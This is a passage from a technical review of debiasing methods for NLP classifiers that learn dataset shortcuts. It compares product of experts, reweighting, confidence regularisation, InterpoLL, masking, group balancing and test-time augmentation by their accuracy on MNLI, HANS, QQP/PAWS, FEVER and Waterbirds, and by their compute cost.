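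Example reweighting cuts an example's weight to less than a fifth when the biased model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, which would apply to more than half of QQP. Product of experts also loses more accuracy on QQP, with a drop of 7.6 points on its paraphrases compared with 1.6 on the MNLI test set. Confidence regularisation lost nothing on MNLI but 3.4 points on QQP's paraphrases. Utama and colleagues point out that most of its softened target labels on QQP are close to uniform, which may be too weak a training signal.

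Adding counterexamples to the training data can make product of experts overcorrect. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested on the other PAWS pairs. With standard training, accuracy gradually rose on non-paraphrases and fell slightly on paraphrases. Both changes were larger with product of experts, which reached 93% on non-paraphrases but dropped to about 40% on paraphrases. A bias model that relies on word overlap confidently misclassifies PAWS non-paraphrases, so a few such pairs can strongly influence training.

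Some experiments plant a label in the training examples and vary how often it gives away the answer. He and colleagues did this on SNLI by adding a label to the start of each hypothesis. Standard models began to lose accuracy steeply once the label gave away the answer in more than 60% of the training examples. Debiased models lost less, and their losses also came when the label gave away the answer very often.

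If the planted label is right on every training example, all the models drop to chance accuracy once it becomes random. Standard training does not favor learning from the sentences over copying the planted label, and product of experts gives the main model no gradient.

Sanh and colleagues ran a smaller version with 20,000 MNLI examples and TinyBERT as the bias model. The planted label was correct with a chosen probability and wrong otherwise. When that probability reached 0.9, TinyBERT scored 0% on the evaluation data. A model that follows a random label would score about 33%, so the planted labels in the evaluation data were probably always wrong.

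As the probability that the planted label was right rose above 60%, the main model lost accuracy more slowly with product of experts than with standard training. It still lost accuracy as the probability approached 1, a range Sanh and colleagues call a "few-shot regime". With 20,000 examples, a planted label that is right 90% of the time leaves 2,000 counterexamples, and one that is right 99% leaves 200. The number of counterexamples matters as well as their share, so a large dataset should be able to tolerate a more common shortcut than a small one.

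### The calibration of the bias model

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives a label a probability of 0.8, that label should be correct 80% of the time. If the label is correct less often, the model is overconfident.

Xiong and colleagues proved how the bias model's confidence affects in-distribution accuracy when there are two labels. Let y be the more likely label given the whole input, shortcut included, and let P(y) be its probability. The best possible main model under product of experts divides this probability by the bias model's prediction, so it still chooses y only if

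P(y) / b(y) > (1 − P(y)) / (1 − b(y))

which simplifies to

b(y) < P(y)

The main model does not choose the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias model assigns a higher probability to that answer than the whole input justifies.

In the earlier example with two labels, the whole input gave the first label a probability of about 0.90. The accurate bias model gave it 0.8, and the overconfident one gave it 0.95. Only the overconfident model made the main model switch to the second label, because only its probability was above 0.90. This loss is avoidable because the shortcut and the genuine evidence both favored the first label.

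An accurate bias model can also make the main model switch labels. Suppose the rest of the input supports the first label with a probability of only 0.3, instead of the 0.7 in the earlier example. The whole input then gives the first label a probability of 0.63, so it is still the best guess in distribution. But the bias model gives it a higher probability, 0.8, so the main model chooses the second label. This part of the accuracy loss is unavoidable, because a model that ignores the shortcut has to choose the second label here.

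In their other theorem, on robustness, smaller errors in the bias model's probabilities are enough to do harm when the genuine evidence leaves more doubt about the label. Calibration should therefore matter more for NLI, where people often disagree about the right label, than for recognising a bird in a photograph.

Xiong and colleagues tested this by recalibrating the bias model before training the main model. Temperature scaling divides the bias model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible transformation and can change the predicted label. The table shows BERT's accuracy with product of experts, averaged over five runs. Standard training gave 84.2% on MNLI.

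| Bias model | Test | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 82.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| | HANS | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | MNLI | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| | HANS | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Hypothesis-only | MNLI | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| | Hard MNLI examples | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Temperature scaling recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost on MNLI with the word-overlap bias model, and 1.4 of the 3.5 points lost with the BERT trained on 2,000 examples. Accuracy on HANS did not fall in either case, so there is no sign that the main model went back to using the shortcut.

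The hypothesis-only result is a useful contrast. That bias model started out underconfident, so recalibration made it more confident, and accuracy on MNLI fell slightly, as the theorem predicts.

Temperature scaling gives clearer evidence of how calibrating the bias model affects the main model than Dirichlet calibration does. Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap bias model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so its effect on the main model isn't due to better calibration alone.

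Xiong and colleagues also set the temperature by hand, from 0.7 to 1.5, and found that a less confident bias model left the main model with higher in-distribution accuracy. But the aim is to make the bias model's probabilities accurate. Raising the temperature beyond that point would bring back some of the main model's reliance on the shortcut, and a high enough temperature would amount to standard training.

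The results outside MNLI are less clear. On FEVER, temperature scaling lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 82.0%, while Dirichlet calibration raised it to 87.1%, the same as standard training. Xiong and colleagues do not use FEVER to check the theorem on in-distribution accuracy, because its development set has a different mix of labels from its training set. On a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, product of experts scored between 94.6% and 94.7% with or without recalibration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less disputed, which would make calibration less important.

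### The strength of down-weighting

In debiased focal loss, the exponent γ sets the strength of the debiasing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI with different values of γ. As γ increased, accuracy fell steadily on the full test set but rose on the hard subset over a wide range of values. They found a similar trade-off with BERT.

They also report scores for BERT on MNLI and HANS with a word-overlap bias model. Standard training scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.9% on HANS. With γ = 2, the scores were 84.0% and 69.3%, a loss of about half a point for a gain of 7.4. Raising γ to 3 lost another 1.2 points on MNLI and gained only 2.7 more on HANS. That extra gain may be overstated, because they chose γ = 3 from five values using HANS itself.

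The diminishing return is expected from the weights. In the earlier toy case, the weighted dataset was worth 36% of the original at γ = 1 and 12% at γ = 2. At γ = 3 it is worth 10.2%, hardly more than the 10% that deletion leaves. A high γ is therefore close to deletion and can reverse the shortcut in the same way.

For two equally common labels, one can work out where the reversal begins. Suppose a cue goes with the first label in a fraction p of cases, and the bias model knows this. The total weight of the examples with each label is

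first label: p × (1 − p)^γ

second label: (1 − p) × p^γ

These are equal at γ = 1, so reweighting removes the association exactly. Any larger exponent turns the cue into evidence against the first label. In the earlier group of 100 examples with three labels, the balance occurs at a γ of about 1.3. Real bias models are less accurate than this, which may be why γ values of 2 and 3 still improved results on HANS.

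Mathew's weighting is much milder. With three labels and an exponent of 1.5, the lowest-weighted example still counts about a fifth as much as the highest-weighted one. ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained language model with 14 million parameters, lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on SNLI, or about 20 of the 9,824 test examples. But its agreement with the hypothesis-only model also fell only from 49.9% to 45.0%. Mathew measured results only for an exponent of 1.5 and simulated the curve for other exponents.

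Stronger debiasing can also lower accuracy both in and out of distribution. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses a separate bias model for each label, with a setting that makes each model concentrate on examples with the shortcut. Raising the setting improved robustness at first, but above 0.2 both accuracies began to fall.

### Useful information in the bias model

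A correct prediction from a bias model is weak grounds for treating an example as worthless, because the bias model also picks up real evidence about the task. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) found that, on two widely used benchmarks, neither a bias model that reads only part of the input nor one with low capacity could accurately predict how the main model would handle a significant portion of the examples. An example that contains an obvious shortcut can still teach the main model something if the model doesn't base its answer on that shortcut. However, the main model might be using a different shortcut, so disagreement between the two models doesn't prove that the main model is reasoning properly.

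*Guide the Learner* (2023) makes the same objection to product of experts, which uses only the bias model's output and can suppress helpful examples. The paper's alternative also compares attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to each model's prediction. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses the problem in images by varying the weights of examples that all agree with the shortcut. Pictures near the boundary between land and water backgrounds keep a relatively high weight, while those that strongly follow the shortcut get a low one. The method had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among methods that need group labels only for validation data.

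Better weights cannot reduce the accuracy loss if the task needs the information in the shortcut features. In the analysis in *Debiasing surgeon* (2024), removing these features improves or harms a predictor depending on a parameter of the dataset.

A good bias model is therefore accurate where the shortcut works and wrong where it fails, which a challenge set can test. On the HANS cases where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, He and colleagues' classifier with hand-made features had an F1 score of 0.0 for non-entailment, so it had captured the overlap shortcut almost perfectly. Their hypothesis-only model scored 44.4, because it doesn't use the premise and so cannot detect overlap. High benchmark accuracy alone is not a good reason to choose a bias model, because the model may have learned the task itself, especially if it reads the whole input.

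Zhao and colleagues choose the bias model more directly, by training a main model with each candidate and keeping the candidate that gives the best accuracy on development examples that contradict the cue. This takes one full training run per candidate, and it would have selected BERT-tiny in their word-overlap experiment despite the loss of 3.8 points on MNLI. If benchmark accuracy also matters, it is better to compare both kinds of accuracy before choosing.

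Using several narrow bias models together does not necessarily increase the accuracy loss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model and a word-overlap model at once, using debiased focal loss. Accuracy on the MNLI development set from other genres was 84.5%, the same as with standard training. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.4% on the hard examples and from 61.9% to 69.1% on HANS. Their method averages the two bias models' predictions, so an example that only one of them can solve keeps more of its weight than if that model were used alone.

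## Methods that reduce the accuracy loss or the compute

Down-weighting lowers accuracy because the main model learns little from examples that can be classified using a shortcut, and it takes extra compute because a second model, the bias model, has to find those examples. Some methods keep more of the training signal. Others reduce the compute used by the bias model, do without it, or avoid retraining the whole network. The methods that need the least compute usually require group labels, which record both the class of each example and the shortcut it contains.

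### Confidence regularisation

Confidence regularisation gives every example its full weight but changes the target that the main model learns. Utama and colleagues carry it out in three steps:

1. They train a teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model, on the whole dataset in the standard way.
2. They soften the teacher's predictions on the examples that the bias model solves.
3. They train the main model to reproduce the softened predictions instead of the labels. Training one model on another's predictions is known as distillation.

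Let t(k) be the probability that the teacher gives to label k. As before, b(y) is the bias model's probability for the true label. The softened target is

S(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − b(y))

If b(y) is 0, the target is the teacher's own prediction. As b(y) approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and all labels get nearly the same probability. Suppose the teacher assigns three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first label is the true one. If the bias model gives the true label 0.9, the target becomes about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. If the bias model gives it only 0.05, the target is 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, almost the same as the teacher's prediction.

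The main model's loss is

−Σₖ S(k) × log p(k)

and the gradient for the score of label k is p(k) − S(k). It reaches zero only when the main model matches the target, so an example that the shortcut solves still has something to teach. In the first case above, the true label is still the most likely one in the target. The main model learns to choose it, but with little confidence. The true label affects the target only through b(y), however, so where the teacher is wrong the main model learns the teacher's mistake.

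With a word-overlap bias model, BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3% while its accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%. Product of experts reached about the same accuracy on HANS (69.2%) but lost accuracy on MNLI. Most of the gain on HANS came from examples whose hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise (52.7% to 66.5%) or a whole clause of it (57.9% to 67.2%). Accuracy also rose on FEVER, from 85.8% to 86.4%, and on FEVER-Symmetric, from 57.9% to 60.5%.

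In other tests, confidence regularisation kept more accuracy partly because it removed less of the shortcut. Against the hypothesis-only shortcut, it raised MNLI-hard accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3%, while product of experts reached 79.8%. On QQP, it lost less than half as much accuracy on paraphrases as product of experts, though it also lost a percentage point on the other pairs. But its accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, compared with 49.9% for product of experts.

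Part of the improvement on HANS comes from distillation rather than from the bias model. When Utama and colleagues distilled the teacher without softening its predictions, accuracy on HANS rose to 64.4%. When they kept the ordinary labels and used the softened probability of the true label to weight each example, it rose to 65.3%. Neither version lost accuracy on MNLI, but reaching 69.1% on HANS required both distillation and softening.

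The main disadvantage is that the teacher needs a full training run. Over four epochs, training the teacher, storing its predictions and training the main model take about 2.1 times the compute of standard training, plus the compute for a small bias model. Anyone who has already trained a standard model, for example as a baseline, can use it as the teacher, and the debiased run then takes about 1.1 times the compute of a standard one. The method also has no settings of its own, so it avoids the search that adds so much compute to some other methods.

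### Returning part of the standard loss

Sanh and colleagues' mixed loss adds the standard loss to product of experts, with a weight α:

−log e(y) − α × log p(y)

Both terms use the same forward pass, so the addition takes almost no extra compute. In the earlier example, product of experts had gradient factors of 0.05 and 0.92, and an α of 0.3 adds 0.15 to each. The example that contradicts the shortcut then has about 5 times the influence of the one that confirms it, instead of 17 times.

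On MNLI, the mixed loss recovered most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS dropped by 15 points. Accuracy on the entailed half rose from 81.1% to 94.5%, so overall accuracy on HANS fell by less than a point, from 68.8% to 67.9%. MNLI-hard accuracy was also higher with the mixed loss (77.6%) than with either product of experts (76.5%) or standard training (77.0%). Whether the mixed loss is an improvement therefore depends on which errors matter most, because it loses about half of the protection against false entailments.

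The weight α controls the trade-off between benchmark accuracy and robustness. On SQuAD, raising it from 0.1 to 1.9 increased F1 from 85.4 to 88.1 and lowered the adversarial score from 56.7 to 55.1. At 1.9, the model was within 0.6 points of standard training on SQuAD and about a point better on the adversarial test. On MNLI and HANS, the same adjustment reduced robustness more.

Annealing brings back the standard loss gradually, by lowering the power to which Utama and colleagues raise the bias model's probabilities in their work on unknown biases. At step t of N, this power is

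1 − (1 − a) × t / N

so it starts at 1 and ends at a. They set a to 0.8. If the bias model gives three labels 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first probability falls to 0.83 by the end of training, and under example reweighting the example's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Even this modest change recovered about a point of accuracy on MNLI.

Lowering the final power further risks losing robustness. Utama and colleagues repeated the QQP experiment with final powers from 1 down to 0, and PAWS scores fell as the power decreased. They considered the trade-off reasonable down to 0.6. At 0, the model performed at the level of standard training on both datasets. The shortcut examples had regained their full weight only at the end of training, so a model can evidently still learn a shortcut that late.

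Even at 0.8, annealing lost more points on PAWS than it gained on QQP. The F1 score on QQP paraphrases rose from 75.7 to 79.4, still well below the 87.9 of standard training. The score on PAWS non-paraphrases fell from 69.9 to 61.8, though standard training reached only 17.6.

### A bias model trained on very little data

Utama and colleagues also reduced the compute needed to train the bias model. For MNLI, they trained a copy of BERT on 2,000 random examples for three epochs. This takes 6,000 single-example training steps, compared with about 1.2 million for three epochs on the full dataset. They chose the sample size and the number of epochs from 20 combinations. Training all 20 takes 75,000 such steps, or about 6% of a three-epoch run on the full dataset.

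Most of the remaining compute goes into predictions. The bias model is as large as the main model, so running it once over the rest of the training set takes about 8% of the compute of a four-epoch run. TinyBERT trains on the whole training set, but its predictions take much less compute, so its total overhead is lower, at about 4%.

The search for a bias model needs no out-of-distribution data. Utama and colleagues looked for one that was right on about 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and gave more than 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9. They used the second condition to select an overconfident model, but overconfidence tends to make the accuracy loss larger. Training on a small sample can also fail. One of ten bias models trained with different seeds never did better than random guessing, although such a failure is easy to spot and the run is quick to repeat.

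### Self-debiasing within one network

A separate bias model may also be a poor guide to what the main model can learn from an example, as *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* found. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds the bias model into the main one. The bias model is a small classifier that takes as input the output of the third of BERT's 12 layers, on the assumption that lower layers mostly encode words and syntax. It adds about 0.5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and trains at the same time as the main model.

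Each model sets the example weights for the other:

- The main model's weight is 1 − b(y) if b(y) is above 0.8, and 1 otherwise.
- The bias model's weight is p(y) if p(y) is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The threshold of 0.8 preserves most of the training signal. If the bias model gives an example's correct answer a probability of 0.7, ordinary reweighting would keep only 30% of the example's weight, but this method keeps all of it. The second rule prevents the bias model from learning examples that are still hard for the main model. During training, the method also adds random noise to the third layer's output, with more noise for the words that the bias model attends to most.

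The method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 83.2% but raised it on HANS from 62.4% to 71.2%. For FEVER, it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 86.9% in distribution and from 55.1% to 63.8% on FEVER-Symmetric. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on QQP and rose by 13.0 points on PAWS.

The second rule restrains the bias model. Without it, the bias model's training accuracy on FEVER rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it solved with high confidence rose from 16% to 28%. The main model's accuracy on the two FEVER tests fell to 83.9% and 60.3%. This fits the earlier finding that a bias model does damage when it learns too much of the task.

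Ghaddar and colleagues state that the method does not affect overall training time, which is plausible for such a small classifier. However, they tuned its three settings on the out-of-distribution test sets, using the same values for all three tasks to limit the resulting advantage.

### Mixing in features from counterexamples

InterpoLL, short for "interpolated learning", changes the representation of an example instead of its weight. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train TinyBERT and divide the training set by its answers. They treat the examples it gets right as the majority, which probably contain a shortcut, and those it gets wrong as the minority. Whenever a majority example x comes up in training, they pick a random minority example x′ with the same label and mix the two:

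z = (1 − λ) × h(x) + λ × h(x′)

Here h is the main model's representation of an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The classifier predicts the shared label from z. In MNLI, for instance, an entailed pair with high word overlap takes on some features of an entailed pair with little overlap. Overlap then predicts the label less reliably, but the example keeps its full weight, so the effective size of the training data does not shrink.

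The table shows average accuracy on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, and on their challenge sets. Korakakis and colleagues ran all the methods themselves with BERT.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2% | 62.3% |
| InterpoLL | 87.4% | 67.1% |

InterpoLL has the smallest accuracy loss and the largest gain of the three. On MNLI alone, it lost 0.3 points of accuracy and gained 13.2 points on the out-of-distribution test. The loss was larger on FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled for abuse, where average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.8% while accuracy on minority examples rose from 35.6% to 61.2%.

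Korakakis and colleagues describe the runtime as comparable to that of standard training, but counting the passes suggests some overhead, because the main model also has to encode the minority example. TinyBERT is right on about two thirds of MNLI, so about two thirds of the examples need to be paired with a minority example. This adds around 22% to the compute if the minority example only goes through a forward pass, and 67% if the gradient also flows back through it. The measured difference in runtime could be smaller if the GPU has spare capacity.

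### Masking parts of a trained model

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, leave a trained model's weights unchanged and look for those responsible for the shortcut. They give each weight in BERT's 12 layers a score and train only the scores, using debiased focal loss. A mask then treats weights with scores below a threshold as zero. The mask can be switched on and off, so one model can have several masks for different shortcuts.

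Storing a mask takes less space than storing a second copy of the model, because a mask needs only one bit per weight. Even a mask covering all of BERT-base would take up less than 14 MB, compared with 440 MB for a second copy at four bytes per parameter. The method does not save training compute, however. The masks took 12 epochs to train, compared with the four that He and colleagues used for standard BERT training, and the method still needs a bias model and a trained main model to start from.

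With TinyBERT as the bias model, training a mask with a debiasing loss lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 82.2% and raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 67.9%. Ordinary debiased training with the same bias model reached 83.0% on MNLI and 67.8% on HANS. More than half of the masked model's loss on MNLI came from masking itself, since a mask trained with the standard loss also lowered accuracy, to 83.2%. On FEVER, the same kind of mask did not improve robustness, and accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric fell from 64.1% to 63.4%.

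Being able to switch masks has some value, because a mask that works against one shortcut can make the model rely more on another. Meissner and colleagues tested this on entailed MNLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, where the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer. The original model scored 78.5%, compared with 74.0% with the TinyBERT mask and 79.0% with a mask trained against a hypothesis-only model.

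The next table compares the methods described so far on MNLI and HANS. The compute overhead is estimated from the number of passes, relative to four epochs of standard training, and excludes tuning.

| Method | Estimated overhead | MNLI | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts (Sanh and colleagues) | 4% | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
| Mixed loss (Sanh and colleagues) | 4% | 84.5% → 83.3% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
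| Annealed reweighting (Utama and colleagues) | 8% | 84.5% → 82.3% | 61.5% → 69.7% |
| Self-debiasing (Ghaddar and colleagues) | under 1% | 84.5% → 83.2% | 62.4% → 71.2% |
| InterpoLL (Korakakis and colleagues) | 25% to 70% | 84.9% → 84.6% | 62.4% → 75.6% |
| Confidence regularisation (Utama and colleagues) | 108% | 84.3% → 84.3% | 61.1% → 69.1% |
| Masking (Meissner and colleagues) | 300% | 84.4% → 82.2% | 62.0% → 67.9% |

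Methods that use more compute do not reliably get better results. Masking has the highest overhead and one of the larger accuracy losses, while self-debiasing adds almost no compute and has the second-highest score on HANS. Differences of a point or two between rows mean little, because the papers used different training settings and HANS scores vary widely between runs.

### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

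None of the methods in the table needs group labels. With group labels, no bias model is necessary, because the labels show which examples contradict the shortcut. Group-balanced training uses them to give each group equal influence. It takes the same number of passes as standard training, so the extra work is labelling the shortcut in every training example.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, standard training with balanced classes reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy and 98.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds. A simple baseline raised these to 90.0% and 98.2%. Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the loss on the worst group, uses the same labels as the baseline and reached 91.4% on the worst group but only 93.5% on average.

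Another option is to balance the groups by leaving out most of the majority. In the same experiments, training on a random group-balanced subset of 10% of the images gave 92.7% accuracy on the worst group and 93.7% on average. Worst-group accuracy was lower with larger subsets, at 87.5% for a 20% subset and 81.5% for an 80% subset. The likely reason is that only about 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background, so these images can make up half of a 480-image subset but only about 6% of a 3,836-image subset.

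Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs far fewer group labels. It trains a new last layer on a small set of examples with balanced groups and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it because, in their view, a network trained in the standard way has often learned the genuine features as well as the shortcut, but relies too heavily on the shortcut when it combines them.

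Training only a new last layer on balanced examples takes very little compute. The frozen network processes each example once, and the new layer trains on the stored results. In a ResNet50 with two classes, that layer has about 4,100 parameters, out of more than 20 million in the network. Even if the balanced set were as large as the training set, one forward pass per example would add only about 0.1% to the compute of a 300-epoch run. Anyone who already has a standard model can apply the method without training another network.

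On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining scored 92.1% on the worst group, while its average accuracy fell by about 1.3 points to 96.7%. On text, it averaged 87.0% in distribution and 62.8% out of distribution in Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, slightly better than product of experts on both.

Last-layer retraining can only recombine features that the network has already learned. This may explain its weaker result on coloured MNIST, where 99.5% of the training images follow the colour shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy there was 74.2%, compared with 81.5% for group-balanced training of the whole network.

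### Training on a selected subset

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* mainly proposes a way to choose a small, balanced subset without group labels. Machine-learning researchers call such a subset a coreset. The selection has four steps:

1. A bias model trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, the examples with the lowest loss get the most weight, which strengthens its preference for the shortcut.
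2. A second model trains for the full number of epochs with a product-of-experts loss, so that it learns what the bias model has missed.
3. The average loss of each example under the bias model shows how well the shortcut solves it. Its average loss under the second model shows how hard the genuine features are.
4. A clustering algorithm separates the examples that the shortcut does not solve. These go into the subset first, and examples that it does solve fill the remaining places. In a 10% subset, the latter cover the whole range from easy to hard.

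A new model is then trained on the subset in the standard way. The table compares the Waterbirds results with those of methods that use group labels. The compute figures are estimates based on the number of passes.

| Method | Group labels | Training compute | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 1.0 | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Selected 10% | none | 2.1 | 91.9% | 92.8% |
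| Selected 20% | none | 2.1 | 90.6% | 96.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation images | 1.0 | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Group-balanced training | training and validation images | 1.0 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Random group-balanced 10% | training images | 1.0 | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The final model trains on a tenth of the data but for ten times as many epochs, so its run uses as much compute as standard training, 3TnF. Selecting the data adds about 3.3TnF if the bias model's predictions are already stored, for a total of 6.3TnF. On Waterbirds, selecting the images and training on them would take about 70 minutes, compared with 33 for standard training. Sorting and clustering the scores takes about a second.

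The compute used to select a subset can be spread across several models trained on it. A subset chosen with ResNet50 also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10.0 points for ResNet101, 8.1 for InceptionV3 and 15.8 for DenseNet121. If ten models that need similar compute are trained on the same subset, the overhead falls to about 11% for each. The second model from the selection stage is already debiased, so someone who needs only one model could keep it and skip the final run.

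The 10% subset lowers average accuracy by 5.1 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 10.8. The 20% subset lowers average accuracy by only 1.3 points and still raises worst-group accuracy by 9.5, so it is the better choice for most purposes. But the user has to choose the subset size, and without group labels they can't directly measure which size is best for the worst group. On UrbanCars-B, a dataset of street scenes, the 10% subset raised both worst-group accuracy, from 66.0% to 84.3%, and average accuracy, from 83.3% to 86.9%.

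### Moving the cost from training to prediction

Debiased training adds nothing to the cost of a prediction. Counterfactual test-time augmentation does the opposite: it leaves the model unchanged and does more work for each prediction. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each input so that it appears once with every possible value of the shortcut, run the model on all the versions and average the results:

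f(x) = Σₛ w(s) × M(x with shortcut value s)

One method averages a model's predicted probabilities over a male and a female version of the same text, using weights that add up to 1. In one test, language models were fine-tuned to tell from a short biography whether someone is a paralegal or an attorney. In the training data, 95% of the paralegals were women and 95% of the attorneys were men.

The simplest choice is to weight the predictions equally. Suppose a biography's content, apart from gender, supports "paralegal" with a probability of 0.7. A model that has learned the training data perfectly gives 0.98 for the female version and 0.11 for the male one, which average to 0.54. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights always rank examples in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. The probabilities can still be wrong, as in this example,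 where the average is 0.54 instead of 0.7.

The weights must match how often each gender appears with this content in the training data to recover the 0.7. Those shares are 68% for women and 32% for men (0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 ≈ 0.70). Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model's text probabilities match its training data, so they also provide checks that switch to equal weights when the estimates look unreliable.

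In the second task, a model judges whether the solution to a maths problem is correct. The shortcut is a final sentence in which the user says that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect or that they are unsure. The table shows the AUROC of models fine-tuned only on the answers, where the checks always led to equal weights. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The shortcut has the same correlation with the label in "matched" test data as in the training data, and the opposite correlation in "reversed" data.

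| Task | Test data | Unedited input | Average over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Matched | 0.964 | 0.676 | 0.786 |
| Maths | Reversed | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | Matched | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| Occupation | Reversed | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Averaging is nearly as good as training on balanced data for occupations, but on maths it removes the shortcut and leaves a weaker model, with AUROC on matched data falling by 0.288. Judging by the model trained on balanced data, about 0.178 of this drop is the unavoidable loss of the shortcut, and the other 0.110 is avoidable. The model is probably weaker because fine-tuning on data with such a strong shortcut taught it little about checking solutions, and editing the input afterwards cannot make up for that.

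The method needs no labelled data or retraining, and with equal weights it works even on a model available only through an API. But the user must know the shortcut and all its values, and be able to change it without changing anything else. For the maths task, a simple rule can replace the sentence. For the biographies, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite each text and Claude Sonnet check the result.

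With three versions of each maths problem, every prediction takes three forward passes instead of one. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,500 solutions for six epochs, which takes about as much compute as 63,000 forward passes. The two extra passes per prediction therefore use as much compute as fine-tuning did after about 31,500 predictions. For the biographies, it probably takes far fewer predictions for the extra compute to match that of fine-tuning, because the classifiers have at most 12 billion parameters and a much stronger model has to write the edits.

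## Whether challenge-set gains show real robustness

Most of the robustness figures so far come from challenge sets, and papers tend to interpret them in the same way. A model that equates word overlap with entailment fails the non-entailed half of HANS. After debiased training it fails less often, so it seems to rely less on overlap and more on what the sentences mean. HANS can test the narrow claim about overlap, but the claim about meaning also covers sentences unlike those in HANS. Utama and colleagues ask whether debiasing methods improve language understanding or are "simply biasing models to other directions".

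### Errors that move to the other label

Half of the hypotheses in HANS follow from their premises, so a model can improve on the other half just by answering "entailment" less often. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half from 26.7% to 56.4% and lowered it on the entailed half from 98.1% to 81.1%.

A simple calculation estimates how much of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. Suppose the standard model switched a random 17% of its "entailment" answers to "not entailed". Its accuracy on the entailed half would fall to 81.1%, as it did under product of experts, and its accuracy on the non-entailed half would rise to 39.4%. Product of experts reached 56.4% on that half, so about 17 of the 30 points it gained need another explanation.

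The table repeats the calculation for other methods, using figures that Sanh and colleagues collected. The last column uses their standard model as the baseline for every method, so it is only approximate for results from other papers.

| Method | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | Non-entailed half after random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Sanh and colleagues) | 98.1% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
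| Product of experts (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.1% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| Product of experts plus standard loss (Sanh and colleagues) | 94.5% | 41.4% | 29.4% |
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7% | 71.2% | 51.7% |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 96.0% | 33.3% | 28.3% |
| Product of experts, unknown shortcuts (Utama and colleagues) | 86.1% | 55.2% | 35.7% |
| The same with annealing (Utama and colleagues) | 88.4% | 47.1% | 34.0% |

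Every method beats random switching, though one does so by only five points. But random switching is a lenient comparison, because the standard model may already assign a lower probability of entailment to the non-entailed examples. If so, raising the threshold for answering "entailment" would correct many of them without retraining. A threshold-independent measure such as AUROC would show whether a method separates the two classes better or only shifts the threshold.

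The gains are also uneven across HANS sentence types. When the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise, Sanh and colleagues' debiased model correctly classifies 35.7% of the non-entailed cases, up from 10.0%, but still labels the rest "entailment".

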